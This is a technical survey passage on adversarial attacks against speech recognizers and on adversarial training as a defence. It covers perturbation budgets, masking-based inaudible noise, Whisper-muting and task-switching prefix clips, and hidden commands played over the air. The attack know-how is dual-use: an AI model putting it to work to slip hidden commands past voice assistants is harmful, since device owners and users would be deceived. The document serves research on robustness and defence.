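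The last column is misleading if read as an SNR, because speech has high peaks and a low average level. In the bottom row, the noise is listed as 14 dB quieter than the speech, but it is 6 dB louder on average. On the reference utterance, Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB corresponds to a largest change of 0.014. If every sample changed by that much, the SNR would be only 11 dB. Their perturbations probably did not change every sample by the maximum, so the real SNRs were likely higher.

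Pauses can also make the segmental SNR much lower than the overall SNR. Suppose a quarter of the utterance is pauses with background sound at a level of 0.0005, and the noise has a constant level of 0.001. The overall SNR is still 34 dB, but the noise is twice as strong as the background in the pauses, which lowers the segmental SNR to about 25 dB.

A fixed L∞ limit also treats recordings unequally. A limit of 0.001 guarantees 34 dB on the reference utterance but only 14 dB on a recording one tenth as loud. Nafez and colleagues avoid this by deriving the limit from each recording's average power P(x):

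‖δ‖∞ ≤ √( P(x) / 10^(27/10) )

For the reference utterance, this gives a limit of 0.0022. The limit guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB, and it is stricter than a 27 dB SNR limit alone because the attacker cannot make the noise louder in one place by making it quieter in another. Results at an L∞ limit of 0.01 therefore involve noise with about 4.5 times the amplitude of the noise in results at 27 dB.

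### Sounds that hide other sounds

None of these measures accounts for how hearing works. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression relies on this effect to discard parts of a recording that listeners wouldn't hear. An attacker can use it to add noise where the speech will mask it.

Qin and colleagues compute which sounds each moment of speech can hide. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measure the energy at each frequency. An audio file does not specify playback volume, so they scale the values to put the strongest component at 96 dB. They then pick out the maskers, which are the spectral peaks loud enough to hear in silence and stronger than any other within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands, and sounds interfere most with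 others in the same band.

Each masker then receives a threshold curve, which is highest at the masker's own frequency and falls away on both sides. By the formulas for these curves, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hides other sound of up to about 72 dB at the same frequency. Masking reaches further upwards than downwards, so the tone hides up to 59 dB one Bark higher, at about 1,165 Hz, but only 45 dB one Bark lower, at about 850 Hz. Adding the curves of all the maskers to the threshold of hearing in silence gives a limit θ(k) for every frequency k in the window.

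The attack adds a penalty to the recognizer's loss for any noise above that limit. If p(k) is the level of the noise at frequency k, the attacker minimizes

L(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

Noise of 55 dB at 1,165 Hz would incur no penalty in the example, but at 850 Hz it would exceed the limit by about 10 dB. The attack raises α by a fifth at intervals while the recognizer still outputs the target sentence, and lowers it when the recognizer does not. Large perturbations were hard to push below the threshold when the attack started with this penalty, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation under an ordinary L∞ limit, then removed that limit while they hid the noise. *E2E-VGuard* used the same form of penalty in 2025.

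Schönherr and colleagues, who took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression, instead scaled the gradient at each time and frequency by how far the noise was below the threshold. They also let the noise exceed the threshold by a set allowance, whose size largely determined whether the attack worked. After 500 iterations on speech, target WER was 2% with no hearing threshold, 36% with an allowance of 20 dB and 138% with no allowance. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) included masking from the start of the attack, which improved SNR and listeners' ratings but also raised the WER.

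SNR can even rank such perturbations in the wrong order. Szurley and Kolter made DeepSpeech output "open the door" for 100 LibriSpeech recordings, first with only an L2 limit and then with an added penalty that weighted each frequency by its masking threshold. Every attack succeeded in both cases. The penalty lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the noise had more than twice the power. But the score from PESQ, which automatically estimates how speech sounds to people on a scale from 0.5 to 4.5, rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Weighting the penalty more heavily raised the score close to the maximum before the attacks began to fail. The study didn't use human listeners, so whether the audio sounded better depends on how well PESQ predicts hearing for this unusual kind of noise.

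### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room to transcribe original and altered recordings. The listeners' WER was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered versions, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. This shows that the noise did not interfere with understanding, but not that it was inaudible, since people can understand speech through noise they hear.

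Their other test measured audibility more directly. Thirty people, three of whom the researchers later excluded, rated the sound quality of several versions of the same speech, music or birdsong. Listeners clearly preferred attacks that used hearing thresholds over those that did not, but normally rated the original higher than either. For one birdsong recording, however, the altered versions often scored about as well as the original.

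Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks. For comparison, they included the older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which does not use masking.

| Listeners' judgment | Unaltered audio | Attack with masking | Carlini and Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
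| Called the recording identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The top row is the most realistic, because someone who hears an adversarial recording usually has no original to compare it with. The difference between 19% and 23% in that row was not statistically significant. In the other rows, some people who listened for the noise could still hear it, which contradicts Carlini and Wagner's description of their own examples as nearly inaudible.

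For this reason, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) later lowered every threshold by 12 dB in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, which attacks models that remove background noise from speech. They also modelled masking over time, since a loud sound hides quieter ones that come just after it and, to a lesser degree, just before. Fifteen audio researchers tried to tell altered clips from unaltered ones and were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, although results varied a lot between people and clips. The attacks still made the denoising models' output unintelligible, so stricter masking does not necessarily protect a model. It may hinder the attacker more against a speech recognizer, where the goal is often to produce one exact sentence.

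### Why a masking budget is awkward for training

A developer who is most worried about attacks masked by the speech might want to use a masking threshold instead of a norm limit during adversarial training. The difficulty is that the threshold is different for every recording, whereas an L∞ limit can be one number for the whole dataset. With Qin and colleagues' windows, which start every 512 samples, the reference utterance has 309 windows with 1,025 frequencies in each, or about 317,000 separate limits. A developer could compute these once and store them, but training pipelines often add background noise or change the speed of a recording each time they use it, and each such change alters the limits.

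PGD's projection step has to match the limit on the perturbation. For an L∞ limit, clipping the perturbation at each sample is enough. For an L2 limit of ε, Szurley and Kolter multiply the whole perturbation by ε / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂), which shrinks it only if its L2 norm exceeds ε. Qin and colleagues use a penalty without a projection step, so the final noise may still exceed the masking threshold.

The perturbation can be projected onto the masking limits with little computation. Schwarzer and colleagues convert it into a spectrogram, reduce any value that exceeds its masking threshold, and leave the phase unchanged. In their experiments this worked better than a penalty similar to Qin and colleagues'. The result may only approximately respect the limits, because the windows overlap and, as Schönherr and colleagues observed, a change at one frequency affects neighbouring frequencies. This projection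 is also unavailable when the attacker simulates a room's echoes. For ordinary digital audio, though, projection does not seem to be the main obstacle.

The number of steps is probably a bigger obstacle to using a masking budget in adversarial training, which is practical only with a few steps. Schwarzer and colleagues ran 5,000 to 20,000 steps per recording, which took about an hour on a data-center GPU. A few steps might still be enough to cause errors within a masking budget, as they are under an L∞ limit, but the published masking attacks do not show whether this is true.

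Training on small L∞ perturbations leaves out some of the changes that listeners are least likely to notice, so the protection may not carry over to them. L∞ limits and masking thresholds allow sets of perturbations that overlap only partly. Szurley and Kolter's masked perturbations had an average SNR of 24.1 dB, which on the reference utterance means an RMS level of 0.003. The largest change to any sample is never smaller than the RMS level, so such a perturbation must exceed an L∞ limit of 0.001 and also the 0.0022 that a 27 dB budget allows. Schönherr and colleagues' strictest setting gave an SNR of 19.4 dB, or a level of 0.005. An L∞ limit also allows noise in a pause, which a masking threshold would forbid because there is little speech to cover it.

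No published recognizer seems to have been adversarially trained within a masking budget. The closest work is *Dompteur*, which removes parts of the audio where an attacker could hide changes. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a Kaldi hybrid recognizer on audio stripped of everything below the hearing threshold and all frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. An ordinary Kaldi model evidently used some of the removed material, since its WER rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when they filtered the audio only at test time. The model trained on filtered audio reached 6.1%.

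They attacked this recognizer with full knowledge of the filter, using 50 recordings and one target sentence. When the filter removed only what people cannot hear, all 50 attacks succeeded, with an average segmental SNR of 3.4 dB. Attacks on ordinary Kaldi that used masking had averaged 8.7 dB and succeeded 37 times. Raising the filter's threshold by 12 dB left two successful attacks, and raising it by 14 dB left none, while clean WER rose to 7.8%. The paper's headline result, that attackers had to add 24 dB more noise, comes from the 12 dB setting and is therefore based on only two successful examples. The results at milder settings are better evidence that the filter made attacks louder, though it did not prevent them.

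Eisenhofer and colleagues also question whether a real attacker would keep to a loudness limit. An attacker could replace the recording with a spoken command, so they impose no limit and aim only to make successful attacks easy to hear. That goal is reasonable for a voice assistant whose owner is in the room, but less useful for a service that transcribes thousands of recordings with nobody listening, because even loud noise may go unnoticed.

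### Noise limited by time or reuse

The masking attacks above tailor the noise to one recording, so the attacker needs that recording in advance. A universal perturbation, such as the noise that made an attention model output "thank you", doesn't require this because the attacker prepares it once for all recordings. The noise usually has to stay under a loudness limit, but it is harder to make the same noise work on speech the attacker has never heard.

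*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) describes such a signal, built for DeepSpeech from 5,000 recordings. It lasts about nine seconds, and the attacker cuts it or pads it with silence to fit each recording. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcript by more than half of its length in characters. On unseen recordings, the success rate was 56% with an L∞ limit of 0.003 and 89% with a limit of 0.009. Random noise with the same limits was far less effective. With the larger limit, the signal's peak was on average 32 dB below the recording's, which the researchers compare to the background sound in a quiet room. On the reference utterance, though, noise that used the full limit would have an SNR of only about 15 dB. The signal also succeeded on 42% of recordings with a recognizer of a different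 design, which the researchers had not used to build it.

It is hard to reuse the same noise across recordings and keep it masked in all of them. The noise has to stay below the lowest of the recordings' masking thresholds, so a pause in any one recording leaves almost no room for it. When Schwarzer and colleagues imposed this condition on attacks against their denoising models, universal perturbations caused only minor damage.

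The attacker can also leave the speech untouched and add a short clip before it. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) prepared a 0.64-second clip for each of eight Whisper models that makes the model behave as if the transcript were already finished. With its clip in front, each model produced an empty transcript for more than 97% of LibriSpeech test recordings. A random clip of the same length had no effect. When the attack failed, mostly on longer recordings, it still shortened the transcripts considerably.

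The clip's samples had a maximum amplitude of 0.02, compared with an average speech level of 0.05. An SNR means little here because the clip and the speech never overlap. Spread over the whole reference utterance, the clip's energy would correspond to an SNR of about 20 dB, but a listener hears the clip alone, with no speech to mask it. Raina and colleagues consider it inconspicuous because it is short, quieter than speech and probably similar to static. It may avoid suspicion in a noisy recording, but being inconspicuous is a much looser standard than being inaudible.

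Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used clips to change the model's task. Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, and the operator chooses which. With the model set to transcribe French, their clips made it translate instead. They tried three budgets on the medium-sized model:

| Maximum amplitude | Length | Average probability that the output was English |
|---|---|---|
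| 0.02 | 0.64 seconds | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 seconds | 62% |
| 2.0 | 5.12 seconds | 98% |

Each recording either switched almost completely or not at all, so the percentages roughly give the share of recordings that switched. The strongest budget barely limits the attacker, since ordinary digital audio cannot exceed an amplitude of 1. Fewer than half of the recordings switched to English at the amplitude and length that had emptied nearly every transcript. Making a model stop transcribing seems to require a much smaller change to the audio than making it perform a different task, just as silencing DeepSpeech took quieter noise than making it output a chosen phrase.

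Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, looked for the quietest and shortest clips that would still silence two small English-only Whisper models. Clips with a maximum amplitude of 0.005 remained effective, as did clips of about 0.4 seconds. They also tried to make the model stop within its first few words instead of immediately, and suggest that this permits even quieter and shorter clips. This is tentative because they ran most experiments only once and training did not converge for the larger model. A clip that silenced most recordings on either model left the other model's transcripts almost unchanged.

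Norm-based limits do not cover attacks that add a clip before the original recording. These limits compare the original and altered recordings sample by sample, but adding a clip leaves the original samples intact and only shifts them later. Adversarial training with an L∞ limit therefore never includes this kind of input, however large the limit.

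## Attacks played through a loudspeaker

Most of the attacks described so far require the attacker to submit an audio file directly to the recognizer, which is realistic for a transcription service that accepts uploads. An attacker targeting a voice assistant usually has to play sound near its microphone, perhaps through a radio broadcast or an online video. In the usual over-the-air threat model, the attacker has white-box access to the recognizer and prepares the audio in advance, but doesn't know the room or the microphone's position.

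### What the air does to a perturbation

Loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies, weaken others and cut off those outside their range. The room adds reflections, because sound reaches the microphone directly and then again, later and weaker, from the walls and furniture. A room impulse response h describes this pattern. It is the recording that a single click would produce, so h(m) is the strength of the sound arriving m samples after the click. The microphone receives the convolution of h with the audio x:

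(h ∗ x)(n) = Σ over m of h(m) · x(n − m)

Suppose the only reflection travels 3.43 metres further than the direct sound and arrives with half its amplitude. At 343 metres per second, it arrives 10 milliseconds later, which is 160 samples at 16 kHz. Each recorded sample is therefore x(n) + 0.5 · x(n − 160). A 1,000 Hz tone completes ten cycles in that time, so the echo reinforces it and raises its amplitude to 1.5 times that of the direct sound. A 1,050 Hz tone completes ten and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels it and lowers its amplitude to 0.5 times. Moving the microphone changes which frequencies are strengthened and which are weakened.

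Background noise adds to this. The recording also starts at an unpredictable moment, so the recognizer splits the audio into windows at different points than the attacker did.

Room acoustics affect both speech and adversarial perturbations, but they disrupt the perturbations much more. Qin and colleagues tested Lingvo, the attention model they had attacked with masked noise, on recordings played in simulated rooms. The rooms raised its WER on ordinary speech from 4.5% to 15.4% and reduced the success rate of perturbations made for direct input from 100% to zero.

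### Averaging over rooms

An attacker who doesn't know the room can look for a perturbation that works in many rooms. The method, expectation over transformation, comes from image recognition, where researchers used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For speech, with a random impulse response h, random background noise w and the target sentence t, the attacker solves

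minimize over δ: average over h and w of L( h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In practice, the attacker samples one or more room impulse responses h at each step and averages the resulting losses. The gradient through the convolution is easy to compute, because raising sample m of the audio by a small amount changes recorded sample n by h(n − m) times that amount.

Changes that help in one room and hurt in another cancel in the average gradient. For example, a change that lowers the loss by 1 in one room and raises it by 1 in another leaves the average loss unchanged, while a change that lowers the loss by 0.3 in both rooms lowers the average by 0.3. Over many steps, the perturbation builds up from changes that work in almost every room.

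A perturbation designed to work in many rooms usually has to be louder than one designed for a single room, because it can't rely on the changes that would be most effective in any one room. To work in all of them, it must be at least as loud as the quietest perturbation that works in the most difficult room. Ettenhofer and colleagues found that including random rooms in an attack on one attention model lowered the average SNR from 22.7 to 15.6 dB, which means about five times the noise power.

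The average must also cover many rooms. When Ettenhofer and colleagues drew from a fixed pool of 32 impulse responses, the recognizer output the exact target in 14% to 18% of simulated tests. A pool of 128 raised this to between 46% and 48%, and generating new rooms at every step raised it to 86%.

### Success in simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to build their attacks and 100 others to test them. They added noise to 100 LibriSpeech recordings to make the Lingvo speech recognizer output full sentences of their choosing. Lingvo output the exact target 63% of the time, twice as often as it transcribed the original speech without error in the same rooms. Allowing slightly louder noise raised the success rate to 65%. Masking could hide the noise better in 81% of the examples, but it lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. Qin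 and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

Ettenhofer and colleagues built attacks with four target sentences of four to nine words, tested them in simulation, and then played each one ten times in a small office. Target WER averaged 36.5% in simulation. In the office, it averaged 94.8% with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and 99.0% at three metres. The attack that had produced "please open the door" in 86% of simulated tests never produced it in the office. The researchers suspect the simulation left out something important, possibly the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone.

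### Commands hidden in music

The earliest successes over the air used music and much louder perturbations. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in songs to attack a Kaldi hybrid recognizer. With direct input, all 12 commands worked at SNRs of 14 to 18.6 dB. For playback, they added random noise to the audio while computing the attack, to imitate the equipment, but did not simulate rooms. They played two commands through three loudspeakers in a meeting room and recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away. Success rates ranged from 60% to 96%, but the SNR was below 2 dB, with the perturbation at about 70% of the song's power. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though none could make out a command.

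Those success rates are the share of words recognized. One of the commands, "Echo ask capital one to make a credit card payment", has ten words, so a rate of 90% could mean that Kaldi got one word wrong every time. The success rate would then be 0% under the exact-match standard that Carlini and Wagner used.

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) attacked DeepSpeech with two four-second music clips. They required exact matches, but their targets were only two or three words long: "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". Their objective averaged over room impulse responses drawn from a set of 615 measurements and added random noise. They also confined the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones distorted less. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a perturbation that worked in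 all ten plays at half a metre and all ten over FM radio. The SNRs ranged from 0.2 to 13.4 dB.

The perfect scores are partly due to selection. Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions of each attack ten times and reported the quietest one that worked all ten times. A version that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of working ten times in a row, so some of the reported versions may not work every time. This doesn't change the main finding, since an attacker can also test many versions and keep the best.

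Without the impulse responses, the attack could still produce "hello world", but only with noise louder than the music, at an SNR of about −4 dB. With the impulse responses, the SNRs were 9.3 and 11.8 dB. Averaging over rooms therefore makes a perturbation louder than one for direct input but much quieter than one that relies on volume alone to work in a room.

### Targets hidden in speech

In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tried to attack Kaldi in rooms the attacker had never seen. For each adversarial example, they sampled up to 2,000 simulated box-shaped rooms, each up to 15 metres long, and took ten gradient steps per room. Processing a ten-second recording took about 80 minutes on one core of a server processor, and four times as long with the most detailed simulation.

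They computed 20 adversarial examples for each condition and played each one five times in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, about three metres from the microphone. They left out examples that were too loud to play without clipping. The table gives the number of examples that produced the exact target, with average target WER in brackets. Its columns show how much of the impulse response the attack simulated. Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB.

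| Reverberation time | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 (42%) | 5 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 20 (33%) |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 (69%) | 2 of 20 (56%) | 2 of 20 (42%) |
| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 (92%) | 0 of 20 (88%) | 2 of 20 (69%) |
| Average segmental SNR | 7.6 dB | 7.7 dB | 3.2 dB |

The longest simulation gave the lowest target WER in every comparison, but it also needed the loudest noise. Masking made the noise quieter but reduced exact successes to two of the 60 examples in the least reverberant setting. In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two of 20 examples worked. One even worked in the office from outside the open door. Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker can compute many examples and needs only one good one, so these low rates are more worrying than they seem.

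It is unclear whether knowing the room helps the attacker. Schönherr and colleagues found that, for attacks on speech, the version built for generic rooms reached a target WER of 42%, compared with 65% for the version adapted to the laboratory. They conclude that the generic attack is better, but across speech, music and birdsong each version had six exact successes out of 60. Ettenhofer and colleagues, by contrast, got better results when they limited their simulation to reverberation times of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, which seemed to match their office. Target WER for "please open the door" fell from 95% to 75%, and 8.4% of plays produced the exact sentence.

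These attacks remain difficult against newer recognizers. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* describes a 2026 attack that adds up the loss over more than 700 simulated rooms at every step. Played through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop, the best version produced the exact target in four of ten plays. Without random time shifts, only one of ten worked, and without room simulation none did. The attack also failed in all ten plays without a penalty for audible noise, but the version with the penalty had run for 11.5 hours instead of one, which may explain the improvement. The noise was still audible even with the penalty.

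### Causing errors from across the room

Recent physical attacks that aim only to cause errors have done better, even without access to the recognizer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, present such an attack as a way to protect conversations from automated surveillance. They apply the same precomputed change to a neural network's internal representation of every recording, and they include room impulse responses when computing that change. They played ten examples three times each to three voice assistants and kept the best result. An example counted as a success if more than half of the characters were wrong.

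At 10 centimetres, all ten examples succeeded against Google Assistant and Siri, and four succeeded against Alexa. At 50 centimetres, five succeeded against Google Assistant, eight against Siri and three against Alexa. The experiment did not include unaltered speech at the same distances, so the room may have caused some of the errors. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes that comparison for a related attack, which raised WER from 7.5% to 78.2% on 100 utterances played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones.

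### What adversarial training would have to cover

The recording of an attacked utterance is h ∗ x + h ∗ δ, the reverberant speech plus the reverberant perturbation. If the equipment doesn't distort, no sample of h ∗ δ can exceed ε times the sum of the absolute values of h, or 1.5ε in the single-echo example. So in principle, a developer could cover these attacks by training on reverberant speech with an ordinary L∞ limit, if the limit is large enough.

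A training budget that covers attacks played through a loudspeaker would have to be much larger than the small digital budgets. On the reference utterance, which has an RMS level of 0.05, noise at the SNRs of Yakura and Sakuma's fully successful attacks would have an RMS level of 0.011 to 0.049, compared with 0.0022 under the 27 dB budget of Nafez and colleagues. Near the top of that range, the noise is about as loud as the speech, and an untargeted attack during training could drown out the words, leaving the recognizer little to learn from.

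Alternatively, the developer could simulate the attacker. With eight rooms per step, as Ettenhofer and colleagues used, PGD-7 would require 56 gradient computations before each training update, so training would take roughly 57 times as long as normal instead of eight times. Drawing one room for each recording and running all seven steps through it would take less computation, but the simulated attacker would then know the exact room, which a real attacker normally does not.

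No published recognizer seems to have used either form of training, although Yakura and Sakuma suggested adversarial training as future work in 2018. The nearest examples concern other tasks. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021) describes single-word detectors that developers retrained on FGSM examples or with a related penalty in the loss. They did this to reduce mistakes on ordinary speech, including distant and noisy speech, rather than to resist attacks. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses attacks recorded 0.3 metres from a loudspeaker in a soundproof studio to detect attacks on systems that verify a speaker's identity. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, argues against adversarial training for voice assistants because it can reduce accuracy for ordinary users and may not stop attacks that exploit the signal processing before the neural network.

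Many developers already add simulated reverberation to their training data. This trains a recognizer to transcribe h ∗ x, but the data never include an h ∗ δ chosen to make the recognizer fail. Adding reverberation could conceivably even help an attacker, because a recognizer that responds similarly across rooms may also have gradients that agree more from room to room, so they would cancel less when the attacker averages them.

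## Adversarial training with a sequence loss

Adversarial training for speech keeps the two-layer problem that Mądry and colleagues posed for images and replaces the loss on one label with a loss on a whole transcript. Given recordings x with correct transcripts y, the developer solves

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of ( maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For a CTC model, L is −log P(y | x + δ), where P is the sum of the probabilities of every alignment of the transcript. For an attention model, L is the sum of the decoder's token losses, and for a hybrid model it is the MMI loss.

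Adversarial training is much easier when the model outputs a single label. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (Zaatiti, Hajri and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to distinguish 112 combinations of an Arabic letter and a vowel mark, each spoken alone. A wav2vec 2.0 model reduced every recording to one vector of 1,024 numbers, and a three-layer network classified the vector. PGD only had to make one label less likely. It also seems to have altered the vectors instead of the audio, so each gradient step took almost no computation. Before adversarial training, a perturbation of 0.05 lowered accuracy from 65% to 32%. Afterwards, the drop was only 9%. The abstract reports no loss of accuracy on clean speech, but the paper's figures show a fall from 66% to 59%. With a speech recognizer, every gradient requires a run through the whole model, and a perturbation can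 spoil a transcript in many ways.

### One training step

With PGD-K, a training step goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of recordings with their transcripts and sets the limit ε.
2. It sets δ to zero, or to random values between −ε and ε.
3. It runs the recognizer on x + δ, computes the loss against the correct transcript and changes δ by one PGD step that raises the loss. The recognizer's parameters stay fixed.
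4. It repeats the previous step until it has taken K gradient steps.
5. It runs the recognizer on the finished x + δ, traces the gradient of the loss back to the parameters and changes them to lower the loss.
6. It discards δ. By the time the same recording comes up again, the recognizer has changed and needs a new perturbation.

In the three-frame CTC example, the five alignments of "ab" had a total probability of 0.468 on clean audio, which gives a loss of 0.76. Suppose the perturbation changes the probabilities of a, b and the blank to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 at frame 1 and to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at frame 3, but leaves frame 2 unchanged. The total falls to 0.237 and the loss rises to 1.44. A greedy decoder now outputs nothing, because the blank is the most probable symbol at every frame.

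The parameter update then raises the probability of all five alignments on the altered audio. It gives the most weight to a, b, blank, which is now the most likely alignment, whereas on clean audio the most likely was a, blank, b. Unlike an image classifier, a CTC model can therefore lower its loss partly by learning to output the letters at slightly different times when the audio is under attack.

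During the parameter update, the program treats δ as a constant, as Nafez and colleagues do. Mądry and colleagues justify this with a theorem by Danskin. If δ is the worst perturbation within the limit, a parameter change that lowers the loss at that δ also lowers the worst-case loss. A few steps of PGD will rarely find the worst perturbation for a whole sentence, so training lowers the loss only on the perturbations it finds. A longer search may still find perturbations that fool the trained recognizer, so researchers need to test it with one.

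### Choosing the attack to train on

Raising the loss on the correct transcript is the natural choice because it follows directly from the formula. It also gives some protection against targeted attacks. The probabilities that a CTC or attention model assigns to all possible transcripts add up to at most 1, so if the correct transcript still has more than half the probability under attack, the attacker's target sentence must be less probable. Nafez and colleagues similarly point out that a strong enough guarantee against untargeted attacks would also rule out targeted ones, though they give no such guarantee. Alternatively, the developer can perturb each recording to push the recognizer towards a false sentence, and still train it to output the true one. This imitates a targeted attacker more closely, but each perturbation covers only one of the many ways the transcript could be wrong.

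Using the correct transcript to build the perturbation has a known risk called label leaking. A one-step perturbation is such a simple function of the transcript that the model may learn to infer the transcript from the perturbation, and so appear robust when it isn't. To avoid this, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, build perturbations that make the recognizer's own transcript of the clean audio less likely. But that transcript contains mistakes. If the recognizer transcribes "this" as "thus", a perturbation that makes "thus" less likely may make the correct word more likely. The comparison model in their experiments got roughly one word in five wrong on ordinary test recordings, so this could happen fairly often.

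Their recognizer has both a CTC output and an attention decoder, so there are two losses to attack. (They call it a hybrid, but it has no hidden Markov model.) For the attention loss, they suspected that a sum over the whole sentence would blur perturbations that work at one point in it, so they compute a separate gradient for each window of four tokens, starting a new window every two tokens. They scale these gradients to the same size, add them and take the sign of the sum, as in FGSM. They can also mix the result with the sign of the CTC gradient. In an equal mix, each input value moves by the full ε if the two signs agree and stays the same if they are opposite.

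The mixture made little difference. On adversarial test examples made with the attention loss, the recognizer trained on attention-only perturbations had a WER of 56.8%, and the one trained on the mixture had 58.6%. The comparison model without adversarial training had a WER of 89.9%, but it had about 50 million parameters, compared with 14 million for the other two. Without an ordinary training run of the smaller model, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from adversarial training. The researchers also tested with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

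Kürzinger and colleagues perturb the spectral features, not the waveform. This is simpler because gradients don't have to pass through the feature extraction. However, many feature perturbations don't correspond to any possible recording. Neighbouring frames share most of their audio samples, so a sound cannot change one frame arbitrarily without affecting the next. Training on features may therefore include changes that no attacker could produce. Perturbing the waveform avoids this and makes the limit on perturbation size easier to convert into decibels.

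The limit can be fixed or random. With a fixed limit, the recognizer is trained only on perturbations of about one strength and may adapt to that strength alone. Kürzinger and colleagues therefore drew ε evenly between 0 and 0.3 in feature units. Joshi and colleagues drew it from a log-uniform distribution between 0.0001 and 0.02, which gives each doubling of the limit the same probability, so half of their limits were below about 0.0014 and only 13% were above 0.01. Drawing evenly from the same range would have put half above 0.01 and produced few faint perturbations. On the ten-second reference utterance, their range runs from about 54 dB, which is very faint, to 8 dB, which is plainly audible.

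Finally, the developer can start adversarial training from random parameters or from a finished recognizer. Kürzinger and colleagues did something in between, training normally for five passes through the data and then for another five in which each batch had a 5% chance of gaining an adversarial copy. Joshi and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning, starting from a finished model. Fine-tuning takes less compute, and the recognizer already transcribes well before adversarial training begins. But the recognizer also starts with whatever weaknesses ordinary training left, and a short round of fine-tuning may not remove them.

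### What the gradient steps cost

Each PGD step takes about as long as an ordinary training update, so training with PGD-K takes roughly K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. The table shows this increase for a recognizer that normally needs 20 passes through its training data, as the one in Joshi and colleagues' study did.

| Attack used in training | Runs per batch | Equivalent ordinary passes for 20 epochs |
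|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| FGSM | 2 | 40 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 160 |
| PGD-20 | 21 | 420 |
| PGD-500 | 501 | 10,020 |

If ordinary training took two days, training with PGD-7 would take 16 days and training with PGD-500 nearly three years. Additional GPUs can process more recordings at the same time, but the 500 steps for any one recording have to run in sequence because each starts from the result of the one before.

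Training on clean audio alongside the altered audio adds another run per batch. Attacking only some of the batches saves far more time than leaving out the clean audio. Kürzinger and colleagues attacked 5% of batches, with one gradient step each, and only in the second half of training. Their ten passes therefore took about as long as ten and a half ordinary ones, not counting the time needed to transcribe the clean audio first. Almost anyone has enough computing power for such training, but it exposes the recognizer to only a few weak attacks.

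Adversarial training seems to have come late to speech mainly because of the computing time it requires. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* noted in 2021 that strong attacks take much longer to compute for speech recognition than for classification, and the only earlier example of adversarial training for speech that it mentions used FGSM.

### PGD fine-tuning of a hybrid recognizer

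The 2022 study by Joshi and colleagues is still the most informative test of PGD training on a recognizer, because they fine-tuned with a short attack and then tested with a much longer one. They started from the Conformer hybrid recognizer described earlier, trained on LibriSpeech, and compared three defenses.

The first defense was a denoiser trained on a stored set of attacks and placed in front of the recognizer. The second was adversarial fine-tuning of the recognizer on PGD-7 perturbations. The third joined the denoiser to the recognizer and fine-tuned them as one model, with PGD-7 gradients computed through both networks. They tried two versions of this joint defense, one that updated both networks and one that updated only the denoiser.

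All the attackers in the evaluation knew the defense and had its gradients, and the denoiser trained on stored attacks failed against them. It had learned to remove only perturbations that worked against the recognizer alone. An attacker who computes gradients through both networks looks for noise that survives the denoiser, and its training data contained none. Joint training supplies such noise by generating new perturbations against the current denoiser for each batch.

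The hardest test was PGD-500, which steers the recognizer towards a chosen sentence. With a maximum change of 0.01 per sample, the results were:

| Recognizer | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Recognizer fine-tuned on PGD-7 | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Denoiser fine-tuned on PGD-7, recognizer frozen | 25.4% | 100.1% |

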